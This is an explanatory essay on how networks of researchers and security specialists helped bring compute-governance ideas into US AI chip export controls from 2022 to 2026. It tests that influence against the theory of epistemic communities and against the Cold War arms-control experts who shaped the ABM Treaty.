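# How technical expert networks carried compute governance ideas into national security policy

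## Compute, chips and the offices that control their export

Compute governance means influencing how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling computing hardware or knowing who holds it. From about 2018 a few researchers, many of them at universities and think tanks, argued that the most capable AI systems depend on chips that only a handful of firms can make, so a government could use its influence over who buys those chips to shape the technology. Some of these researchers later took jobs in the White House. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It is hard to establish from this sequence how far the researchers caused the decision, partly because several departments share the power to make it, and partly because any government that wanted to slow China down would have been tempted to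 exploit the industry's reliance on so few firms.

### Training and the chips it needs

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a stretch of text into an output such as the next word. The parameters start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. To train the model, a computer feeds it some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, works out which way each parameter should move to improve the prediction, and shifts all of them by a small step. It repeats this over billions or trillions of words.

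Compute is the computing power that this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text: two to produce the guess and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives

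6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The American company Nvidia released the H100 chip in 2022, and analysts still use it as a unit of measurement. It can perform at most about 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Training GPT-3 would take about 25 years on one H100, or about nine days on a thousand. Later models have taken more than a hundred times as much computation. FLOP is a total, like the distance a car has driven, while a chip's speed is a rate, so a rule about chips has to set a speed and a rule about training runs has to set a total.

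Nearly all the arithmetic in training an AI model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can happen at the same time. Ordinary processors are poorly suited to this work. An AI chip has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel, fast memory to supply them with data, and fast links to other chips so that thousands of chips can work on one model. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first sold for video games.

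Few companies design the most advanced chips of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, follows the flagship products of six: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States, and Huawei and Cambricon in China. A few companies also own most of the world's AI computing power, which equalled about 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most chipmakers do not publish their sales, so these figures are reconstructed from revenue figures and scattered disclosures, with considerable uncertainty.

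### Who makes the chips

Engineers use electronic design automation software to plan the placement of a chip's tens of billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics lead the market for this software. All three have their headquarters in the United States, though the German company Siemens owns Mentor. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described this market in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published just after the October 2022 controls. The paper also cited an estimate that Nvidia then accounted for 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. That share reflected both the speed of Nvidia's chips and customers' reliance on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming platform. Programmers had spent years writing AI software on CUDA, and a customer who left Nvidia had to leave CUDA as well.

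Nvidia designs its chips but outsources their manufacture to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's leading AI chips. Samsung, in South Korea, is a distant rival. Another South Korean firm, SK Hynix, leads in the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

The factories in turn depend on the companies that build their machines. A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern of each layer onto a disc of silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* points out that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. American and Japanese firms supply most of the other tools, which deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. CSIS found no advanced chip factory that operated without American technology. Much of the equipment also needs the seller's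 engineers on site to advise and repair, so the buyer still depends on the seller long after delivery.

A supply-chain chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that a government with authority over them can cut off everyone further along. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank from which several people in this account later came, argued that export controls could serve as a tool of nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous weapons from spreading, because only the United States and a few democratic allies produced advanced chips and many of the inputs to them. That monopoly has since weakened a little. Huawei sells its own Ascend AI chips, which some experts say it had made in Chinese factories.

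American leverage is also incomplete. The United States is strong in design, software and many kinds of equipment, but the most advanced factories are in Taiwan and the lithography machines come from the Netherlands. Washington has therefore both asked its allies to adopt matching rules and claimed authority over goods made abroad.

### Licences, lists and foreign factories

An export control requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons and munitions, and the Treasury handles restrictions that follow from financial sanctions. The Commerce Department covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses and include AI chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations, maintains the Commerce Control List of sensitive items, and decides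 on licence applications together with other departments. The bureau's present authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

A licence requirement can attach to the item, the buyer or the buyer's purpose. It can also cover help from American citizens and companies, even when no American product is involved. The requirement is not a ban in law, and much of its effect depends on the standard BIS applies to applications. For the chips in the October 2022 controls, that standard was a "presumption of denial", under which the applicant has to persuade officials to make an exception. CSIS judged the result to be a ban in practice.

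The Entity List is the main instrument for controlling buyers. It names foreign companies, institutions and people whose activities US officials consider contrary to national security or foreign policy, and anyone sending them controlled goods needs a licence. Its weakness is that it covers only the parties it names. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds military supercomputers. CSIS reported that the university kept building them with the same Intel processors, which it bought through shell companies. Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS never listed Honor, so the new company could resume dealings with American suppliers.

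BIS tried to close this kind of gap in September 2025 by extending the list to any company at least half owned by listed entities. By one estimate, that added 20,000 companies in China alone. Commerce suspended the measure for a year after the American and Chinese presidents met in October (Koren and Spicher, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*).

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to some items made abroad. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* can cover an item that is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip with American software and hires a factory in Taiwan to make it on American machines. The factory needs a US licence to ship the chip to Shanghai, even if no part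 of it ever enters the United States. A factory that ignored this requirement would risk losing its supply of American equipment.

The foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to some goods made abroad, dates from 1959, but its reach grew quickly once Washington turned to chips. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied it to foreign firms that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, and in October 2022 to advanced chips bound for China. In December 2024 BIS extended it to certain foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one American-origin chip. Because that definition included chips from any factory with American equipment, CSIS concluded that practically every chip on earth now counted as American. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the version for AI chips applied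 to destinations worldwide by November 2026. Most allied governments have no comparable power. They can restrict particular goods, as the Netherlands and Japan did with chipmaking equipment in 2023, but they usually coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which needs unanimity to add an item, so Russia, as a member, can block additions.

### Who decides

The 2018 export control law, in the U.S. Code section *Administration of export controls*, directs the President to rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and on the Director of National Intelligence. Energy is included because its laboratories maintain the American nuclear arsenal and employ people who understand supercomputers.

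President Clinton's 1995 executive order, *Administration of Export Controls*, sets the procedure for individual licences and remains in force with amendments. Defense, State and Energy may each review any application, and a department that gives no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce appointee, makes the decision. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, and finally to the President. The process has a limit of 90 days, though the order does not count several kinds of delay.

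The Entity List has its own committee of the same four departments, with the Treasury joining where appropriate. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add a name, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list unless someone higher up overrules it.

Writing a new rule is a different process, which matters more here because the October 2022 controls were a rule. In its December 2024 report *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described how the controls were developed. Only the Commerce Department drafted the text. Energy Department specialists gave technical advice, a standing committee of industry and government members advised on how to limit disruption to markets, and six other departments reviewed the draft. BIS issued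 the controls as an "interim final" rule, which it could enforce before the public had finished commenting. It said it did this partly to stop Chinese buyers from stockpiling. As a result, most outsiders could respond only once the policy was in force.

The National Security Council (NSC) is the President's forum for foreign and defence policy, and its White House staff coordinate the departments. It has no seat in the licensing procedure, but BIS officials told GAO that information from the NSC in January 2022 had informed their work on the first chip rule, which they began that spring. The council's part was more open in November 2026, when BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to AI chips as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. This was a clear departure from the division of labour that GAO had described. NSC staff can therefore have considerable influence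 over which rules the government writes, even though they have no vote on licences.

### Effective altruism and AI safety

Many of the researchers in this history had ties to effective altruism, a movement that took shape in Britain and the United States around 2010 and whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Some members and donors came to prioritize possible threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI. The movement overlaps with the AI safety research community, whose members study how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control. They work in universities, companies and non-profit groups, and many have no connection to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded work in both communities.

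### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

- 13 August 2018: The Export Control Reform Act becomes law.
- 2019: Georgetown University opens CSET.
- 2020: BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips for Huawei.
- March 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created, issues its final report.
- 7 October 2022: BIS releases its first controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
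- 17 October 2023: BIS releases two revised rules, one of them BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- 2 December 2024: BIS tightens the controls again and adds 140 companies to the Entity List.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
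- 15 January 2026: BIS publishes its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.
- 19 November 2026: The rule on remote access to AI chips takes effect.

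## What an epistemic community is and how to test its influence

It is hard to tell whether researchers caused the chip controls, and political scientists have faced this problem before. In fields such as ozone protection and nuclear arms control, specialists also argued for a policy that governments later adopted. Political scientists often call such a group an "epistemic community", from the Greek word for knowledge.

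The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

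- principled beliefs, or values that give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs, or an account of what produces the problem and which policies would lead to which results;
- tests of validity, or criteria of their own for judging whether a claim about the field is sound;
- a common policy enterprise, or practical work on the same set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

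The members need not be natural scientists. Economists, engineers and lawyers can qualify if society values what they know.

### How experts gain influence

Haas's mechanism starts when officials are uncertain about the consequences of a problem, often after a shock has made their usual procedures useless. They need to know how some physical or social process works and what would happen if they interfered with it, and they cannot learn this from raw data or guesses about a rival's intentions. Specialists who explain it also frame the problem by picking out the facts that matter and ruling out some options as unworkable. They may even change what officials take the national interest to be. For example, an official who has never thought about chip factories might learn of ASML's monopoly and conclude that the United States has an interest in who buys ASML's machines.

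Some of the specialists then take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies or advisory bodies. Their influence can therefore last long after the original shock, because people who share the framing draft the papers on which later decisions are based.

Haas also wrote that leaders may seek expert advice to justify a policy they have already chosen for political reasons. The experts may then be limited to working out the details, predicting who will object and building support, and leaders can easily blame them if the policy fails. Experts who enter government this way still sometimes turn the policy towards their own goals. But consultations, reports and appointments can occur whether leaders want guidance or justification, so they are weak evidence that experts caused a policy.

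Haas concluded from a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War that expert networks influence the form of particular policies, but that the international distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow the experts' preferences. This distinction between the form of a policy and the decision to have one is useful for analyzing the chip controls.

### Interest groups, movements, coalitions and cultures

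Members of an interest group or a social movement share aims, but they need not agree about how the world works. A campaign against whaling can include people who believe that whales are close to extinction and people who simply think killing them is wrong. Members of a profession such as economics share methods and many causal assumptions, but no single set of political values. A smaller group within the profession, such as the followers of John Maynard Keynes, may form an epistemic community. In the international dispute over whaling, scientists who studied whales were the epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and environmentalists formed a lobbying coalition.

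An advocacy coalition is broader than an epistemic community because it includes officials, legislators, campaigners and journalists as well as researchers. Its members hold similar beliefs about a policy and work for it over many years. Their influence can come from votes, money or publicity as easily as from expertise.

An "epistemic culture" is the set of habits and institutions through which a field produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Unlike an epistemic community, it need not have a policy aim. AI safety has a distinctive epistemic culture. Its members exchange ideas on online forums, advise students on careers, forecast AI progress, write research papers and run prize competitions, and newcomers tend to absorb moral convictions and technical claims together.

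Haas also offered a test based on conduct. Members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs. In the ozone case, atmospheric scientists who worked for a company stood by their scientific conclusions even though these hurt its immediate economic interests.

For compute, the relevant evidence might be a method of training leading models with a hundredth of the usual computation, or a Chinese factory that matched TSMC. An expert whose case for export controls depended on scarce chips should then stop recommending the controls or explain what else supports them. Haas also expected members to respond to new information by arguing intensely among themselves and then revising their consensus. This makes the test difficult to apply in practice, because outsiders can't easily tell an honest revision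 from a search for a new excuse. The test would be much clearer if experts said in advance what would change their minds.

### When experts persuade

Twenty years after Haas's essay, Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, sorted other scholars' findings into five groups of conditions under which experts are more likely to persuade:

- Scope: the issue is new, complex or politically prominent, or officials are unhappy with past policy.
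- Political opportunity: the experts can reach all the top decision-makers and can anticipate what other parties will want.
- Phase of the policy process: they try to set the terms of the early debate, or they work on its technical stages.
- Coalition building: they have high professional standing, and their rivals are less united or less sure of their aims.
- Policy field coherence: there are respected numerical data, the issue concerns natural systems more than social ones, and the experts' goals are compatible with the norms of existing institutions.

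These findings come from separate studies, many of them about the European Union, and Cross did not test them together. Her hypothesis gives more weight to the group's internal cohesion, which she would measure by how members are chosen and trained, how often they meet, and how far they share professional norms and a culture. She also doubted that more uncertainty means more influence, since uncertainty is the normal state of international affairs.

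Chip controls meet several of the conditions. The subject is technical, analysts can count chips and operations, and much of the work went into drafting a rule. But the condition about institutional norms makes it hard to establish cause. Experts do well when they recommend what an institution is already inclined to do, and in those cases the institution might have acted without them. A proposal to slow China's military development would suit the Defense Department far better than one to slow American AI companies, so its adoption would be weak evidence that the experts had changed anyone's mind.

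In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied Cross's five conditions to AI researchers, engineers and campaigners, mainly in the United States and Europe. The cases ran from 2013 to 2019 and included an open letter on autonomous weapons signed by 4,500 AI and robotics researchers, several efforts to write principles for safe AI, and protests by technology workers. In the best known of these protests, about 3,000 Google employees opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract.

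Belfield judged all five conditions favourable. AI was a new and prominent issue, researchers had access to company leaders and politicians, there were good data on matters such as bias and error rates, and the community had become involved early and was fairly united. The opportunity for influence would probably shrink as the novelty wore off and the terms of debate settled. Belfield's main doubt was about the community's cohesion, particularly over military work, where those who favoured cooperating with armed forces might turn out to be the more united side.

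The analysis has no comparison cases in which the conditions were absent, so it shows that the conditions are consistent with the community's successes but not that they caused them. It also covers a much larger group than the compute network, and that group's best-known campaigns opposed military uses of AI. The researchers who took their ideas about chips into national security policy chose different allies.

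### How well the compute network fits

Of Haas's criteria, the network best fits the one on shared causal beliefs. Its members agreed that control over chips gives a government influence over who builds the most capable AI systems. They agreed less on what that influence should be used for. Someone worried about AI safety might value it because it could buy time to make AI reliable, or reveal who was training a dangerous model. A specialist in Chinese military power might value it because it would preserve an American lead. Haas's causal beliefs link a policy to the outcome its supporters want, and these two people agree on only the first half of that chain.

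The network fits the criterion of shared principled beliefs worst. Many members had ties to effective altruism or AI safety and wanted to reduce the risk that advanced AI, including American systems, poses to everyone. Others were security specialists with no particular commitment to AI safety. They were concerned with the balance of power between the United States and China, and could support chip controls without believing that AI might escape human control. Even the purpose of AI safety research is not fully settled. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simple view of the field, on which it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause, is in tension with how its researchers and organizations talk about their work.

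The criterion of shared tests of validity fits in part. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. This is compatible with Haas's definition, which requires only that members agree among themselves on how to judge a claim. But such agreement is a weaker basis for authority over outsiders, who have to trust standards they did not set.

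Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate this research community is from AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as discrimination by algorithms. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that did not belong. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored papers and authors by their balance of safety and ethics keywords, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

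In that map, 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined two people from the same field. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. (The overall share is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields lowers each field's figure but counts only once in the total.) A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9 per cent of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller would have expected 21.5 per cent if the field labels had been random.

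The divide is real, but some of the results are less dramatic than they first appear. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the labels were randomly shuffled, so most of this concentration reflects the general importance of prolific authors in research. By the same keyword scores, 51 per cent of the authors in the map had a mixed record. Co-authorship is also only indirect evidence of common standards, and conference papers leave out the think-tank reports in which much of the debate about chip controls took place. The security specialists in the compute network would hardly appear in these data. Their field has its own ways of checking claims, using sources that include trade records, company filings and intelligence reports that outsiders cannot see.

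The network fits the criterion of a common policy enterprise well if that enterprise is defined as controlling advanced chips. It fits much less well if the definition includes the purpose of those controls, because a rule meant to reduce the risk from all advanced AI would also have to cover American developers.

This may not disqualify the network. In a similar case from Haas's own work, several groups of natural scientists worked with an ecological epistemic community to control pollution in the Mediterranean. They shared some of its causal beliefs but not all of its values, and Haas treated them as allies rather than members. Adler (1992) describes the arms-control experts of the Cold War as several factions with common ground against their rivals, which suggests that a community can be influential without being uniform.

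The compute network looks most like an alliance between a safety-minded epistemic community and security specialists who agreed with it about chips. A success for the alliance is therefore not necessarily a success for the safety community. If the government adopted chip controls for the security specialists' reasons, the controls would at first look much the same as controls adopted for safety reasons. The difference would emerge later, when officials had to decide what the controls were for.

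### Circularity and bargaining

One objection is that the concept is circular. A historian starts with a policy, finds experts who wanted it, notices that they agreed with one another, calls them an epistemic community and credits them with the policy. This leaves out experts who wanted something else, though there may have been many of them with equally good arguments. Claire Dunlop, one of the critics Cross discusses, raised the related difficulty that Haas did not make clear which of the definition's four parts explains what the experts want. If their values mostly explain it, it is harder to attribute their influence to knowledge.

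A historian can answer the charge of circularity by defining the community before testing its influence. A community defined by what its members wrote in 2019 could turn out to have had no effect in 2022. Haas recommended identifying the members and their beliefs from evidence such as early publications, testimony and speeches, then tracing what they did and whom they influenced at particular times. The historian should also identify credible alternatives that their influence ruled out, look for other explanations of the officials' behaviour, and compare countries or organizations where the experts were active with others where they were not. Dunlop's objection is harder to answer for the compute network, because its members agreed on the causal claims but differed in their values.

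Chip controls also make the comparison between countries difficult. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their 2023 restrictions under American pressure to match US rules, so these cases provide little evidence of what governments do without such experts. It may be more useful to compare proposals that became policy with proposals from the same experts that did not, or departments that employed these experts with departments that did not.

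David Toke and Ronald Krebs, whose arguments Cross summarizes, each raised a form of the objection about power. Both thought that scholars had assumed too readily that experts could get a hearing. Krebs added that experts may reflect the interests and culture of their own country, and that leaders consult them far more on technical details than on basic questions of foreign policy. Cross replied that experts often work inside government, where access is easy. That answers the point about access, but someone chose those experts, and an official who already wants chip controls has good reason to hire people who know how to design them.

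The negotiation scholar James Sebenius made the most constructive criticism of Haas's approach in *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation* (1992). He described epistemic communities as natural coalitions of "believers" who try to recruit enough allies to win. These communities ultimately have to exercise their influence through bargaining, but Haas's approach contained almost no theory of bargaining. Sebenius proposed that experts exert influence by changing the perceived "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that every party would prefer to no deal.

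Suppose two departments disagree about the chip speed above which an exporter needs a licence. On an invented scale, the Defense Department will accept any threshold up to 60, but the Commerce Department, worried about lost sales, will accept nothing below 80, so they cannot agree. Experts then persuade Commerce that few civilian customers in China need chips faster than 50, and Commerce lowers its minimum to 50. Any threshold from 50 to 60 is now acceptable to both. The experts have made a deal possible, but where in that range the threshold falls depends on other things, such as which department the President supports and which can wait longer for a deal.

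The epistemic community framework seems more accurate than the view that officials either obey experts or ignore them. It also separates knowledge from other kinds of leverage. Belfield used a second framework, drawn from labour bargaining, to analyse the AI community's campaigns, because AI staff were scarce and companies had reason to keep them happy. Google's employees understood the technology behind Project Maven, but they could also quit. Policy researchers rarely have that kind of leverage, so they depend more on allies inside government.

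### Evidence that would separate cause from support

A sensible test separates whether, when and how the government restricted chips, since experts may have determined one of these and not the others. Some of the most visible evidence is of little help. If a government rule and a think-tank report use similar wording, officials may have learned from the report, or they may have found it a convenient statement of what they already thought. An expert's move into government is ambiguous in the same way. Evidence about timing, rejected alternatives and disagreement is more useful, because there the two explanations predict different things.

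If experts caused a policy, one should observe that:

- they proposed the measure, with its main details, before the responsible officials favoured it;
- officials who were undecided or opposed changed their position after hearing the experts' causal argument, and gave that argument as their reason in records from the time;
- a credible alternative had support inside government and lost it because of the experts' advice;
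- the policy contains choices that came from the experts and that officials would probably not have made by themselves;
- officials followed the advice even when it was costly or unwelcome to their own department;
- comparable departments or governments that lacked such advice, but had similar interests and powers, acted later, differently or not at all.

If experts only supplied arguments for a policy, one should observe that:

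- senior officials had already decided on the goal, or had begun similar measures, before the experts became involved;
- officials consulted them mainly on technical details or on how to justify the decision in public;
- officials chose or promoted experts who already agreed with them;
- the government adopted the parts of the proposal that suited its existing aims and dropped the rest;
- the policy continued unchanged when the experts revised their advice or objected to how officials were using it;
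- other people were making much the same case at the time, so officials could have found the arguments elsewhere.

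## How arms-control experts shaped Cold War policy

Political scientists developed the idea of an epistemic community partly by studying nuclear arms control. Arms control is also a close precedent for the chip controls, since it involved a dangerous technology, a rival power and a small group of specialists who moved between universities, think tanks and the White House.

In his 1992 essay *The Emergence of Cooperation*, Adler argued that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the shared understanding and practice of nuclear arms control. In his account, strategists and scientists at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea between about 1958 and 1961. The Kennedy administration adopted it and hired some of the people who had developed it. The idea then spread to the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two governments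 wrote it into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nearly all defences against long-range missiles.

### Why a missile defence could be dangerous

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union built bombers, and then missiles, that could quickly destroy each other's cities. Analysts at RAND, a research organization in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force, noticed that these weapons were easy to destroy. A team led by Albert Wohlstetter concluded in 1954 that a surprise attack could wipe out much of the American bomber force on the ground.

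In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the best-known account of how fear of a first strike could start a war that neither side wanted. As *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) summarizes their argument, the side that struck first at the other's weapons would gain "an enormous advantage", and the side that responded slowly would suffer for it. Each government would therefore keep its forces ready to fire at short notice, and in a crisis each might attack only because it thought the other was about to.

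Schelling and Halperin called a situation stable if both sides had more reason to avoid war than to start one, and if shocks and false alarms would not change that. To make a situation more stable, rivals could agree to favour weapons better suited to retaliation than to surprise attack, such as missiles the enemy could not find or destroy. Each country should therefore want the other's retaliatory weapons to survive. This gave the two countries a common interest they could bargain over while remaining enemies.

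It also meant that defences could be harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that each country has 1,000 single-warhead missiles and that a surprise attack would destroy 900 of them. The victim could still fire 100, which is enough to deter anyone. If each side then built a defence that could shoot down 100 warheads, it would stop only a tenth of a full attack, so it would be of little use to a country that waited. But it would stop all 100 warheads fired in retaliation, so a country that struck first might escape unharmed. Both countries would therefore have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

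The obvious response to such a defence is to build more missiles. If a surprise attack would still destroy nine-tenths of a country's missiles, the country would need another 1,000 to get 100 warheads through again. Later writers used "crisis stability" for a low incentive to strike first and "arms-race stability" for a low incentive to build more weapons. By this reasoning, missile defence weakened both kinds of stability.

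Arms control differed from disarmament, which meant getting rid of the weapons altogether. According to the historian Benjamin Wilson in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), arms controllers spent a huge amount of energy arguing that disarmament was utopian. They said that nobody could verify it and that the first country to rearm would have a big advantage. Their own proposal required much less of the armed services, and a government could accept it while still buying missiles, as long as they were the right kind.

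### From seminars to the White House

No two nuclear powers had ever fought a war, so officials had no experience to guide them. Adler argued that leaders' expectations therefore came to depend on the experts' theories and models, which had the authority of science.

The community formed quickly. In autumn 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue, *Arms Control* (1960), with a foreword by Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT. The contributors included Schelling and the Harvard political scientist Henry Kissinger. They also included Herman Kahn, who had made his name at RAND by analysing how a country might survive a nuclear war, and Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to design the hydrogen bomb and distrusted agreements with Moscow. Not everyone who discussed arms control wanted treaties. By August 1961 the MIT political scientist Pool (1961) could report in *On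 Escalation and Deterrence* that people in the field "often assumed" a common interest in stability.

Kennedy took office in January 1961 and made Wiesner his science adviser. McGeorge Bundy, a Harvard dean, became national security adviser and brought in the Harvard economist Carl Kaysen. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recruited several analysts from RAND. John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor and a friend of Schelling, worked on arms control at the Pentagon.

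The experts also had institutions to work through. Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and its chair could speak to the President directly. In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave at least one part of the government a standing reason to argue for agreements. Under Nixon, the agency's director led the American delegation to the missile talks.

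Experts who advised the president directly did not always determine policy. In January 1967 President Johnson asked the current and former White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether a defence against a Soviet missile attack would work, and whether he should deploy one. They answered no to both. Eight months later McNamara announced a smaller system, officially to protect against China. Johnson accepted the technical advice about a Soviet attack, but he also feared that conservatives would punish him for leaving the country with no defence.

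In his 2025 book, *Strange Stability*, Wilson argues that American strategists recommended protecting retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability. This challenges the idea that officials adopted a theory and then drew policies from it. Strategists later often applied the theory inconsistently, to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. Wilson traces those reasons to the experts' ties with weapons contractors and other military institutions, which benefited from more research and development.

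One of Wilson's examples is the case against missile defence that the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Later scientists took them as models of independent public advice. In *Strange Stability*, an essay on Wilson's book, Matias (2026) recounts that their original draft had supported the system, that the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it, and that both men had contracts with weapons makers. This weakens the image of independent scientists restraining the state, but it does not settle whether their argument was sound, and the two physicists did oppose a large weapons programme.

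### How the argument reached Moscow

A treaty needed Soviet agreement, but American experts had few ways to reach their Soviet colleagues. The most important was the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting, and a 1955 manifesto against nuclear war by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein inspired the organizers.

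The political scientist Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed Forces*, used Russian archives and interviews to study these contacts. He concluded that they at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy, because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. On missile defence, his argument has four steps:

- American scientists became worried that missile defences were destabilizing.
- They convinced influential Soviet scientists at Pugwash and related meetings.
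- The Soviet scientists passed these concerns on to political leaders.
- The leaders agreed to limits as a result.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined how well the evidence supports this sequence. There is good evidence that Soviet scientists were persuaded. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case, but later that year, after further informal meetings, he was more sympathetic, according to two American scientists who met him before and after. The American reasoning would have been unfamiliar to him, since the Soviet military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent.

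There is much less evidence about what the scientists told their leaders directly, partly because the Soviet government was so secretive. The scientists did have personal and institutional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to the commission that handled arms control. Soviet officials also attended a December 1967 meeting of a Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

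Soviet policy on missile defences changed. At a summit in June 1967, McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and Kosygin rejected the argument. In 1970 Soviet negotiators accepted in principle an American proposal for very low limits on these defences. This timing fits Evangelista's account, but Soviet officials also heard the argument from American officials and may have repeated it to make the negotiations easier without believing it.

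Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It let each country defend two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, and the two governments cut this to one site each in 1974. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side.

### Oppenheimer, Teller and Team B

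Other scientists with equally strong credentials lost their influence or used it against arms control. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and after the war chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead. Oppenheimer's opponents later cited this advice and his past associations with Communists as reasons to doubt him, and in June 1954 the commission voted 4–1 to deny him access to secret information.

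The 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance ended his career as a government adviser. Few people had more recognized expertise, but he could not advise on nuclear policy without classified information, and officials controlled access to it. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death.

Teller testified against Oppenheimer and became the best-known scientific opponent of a nuclear test ban. He argued that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests and the United States needed to test new weapons, including missile defences. Opponents of a ban could therefore cite an eminent physicist, as its supporters could.

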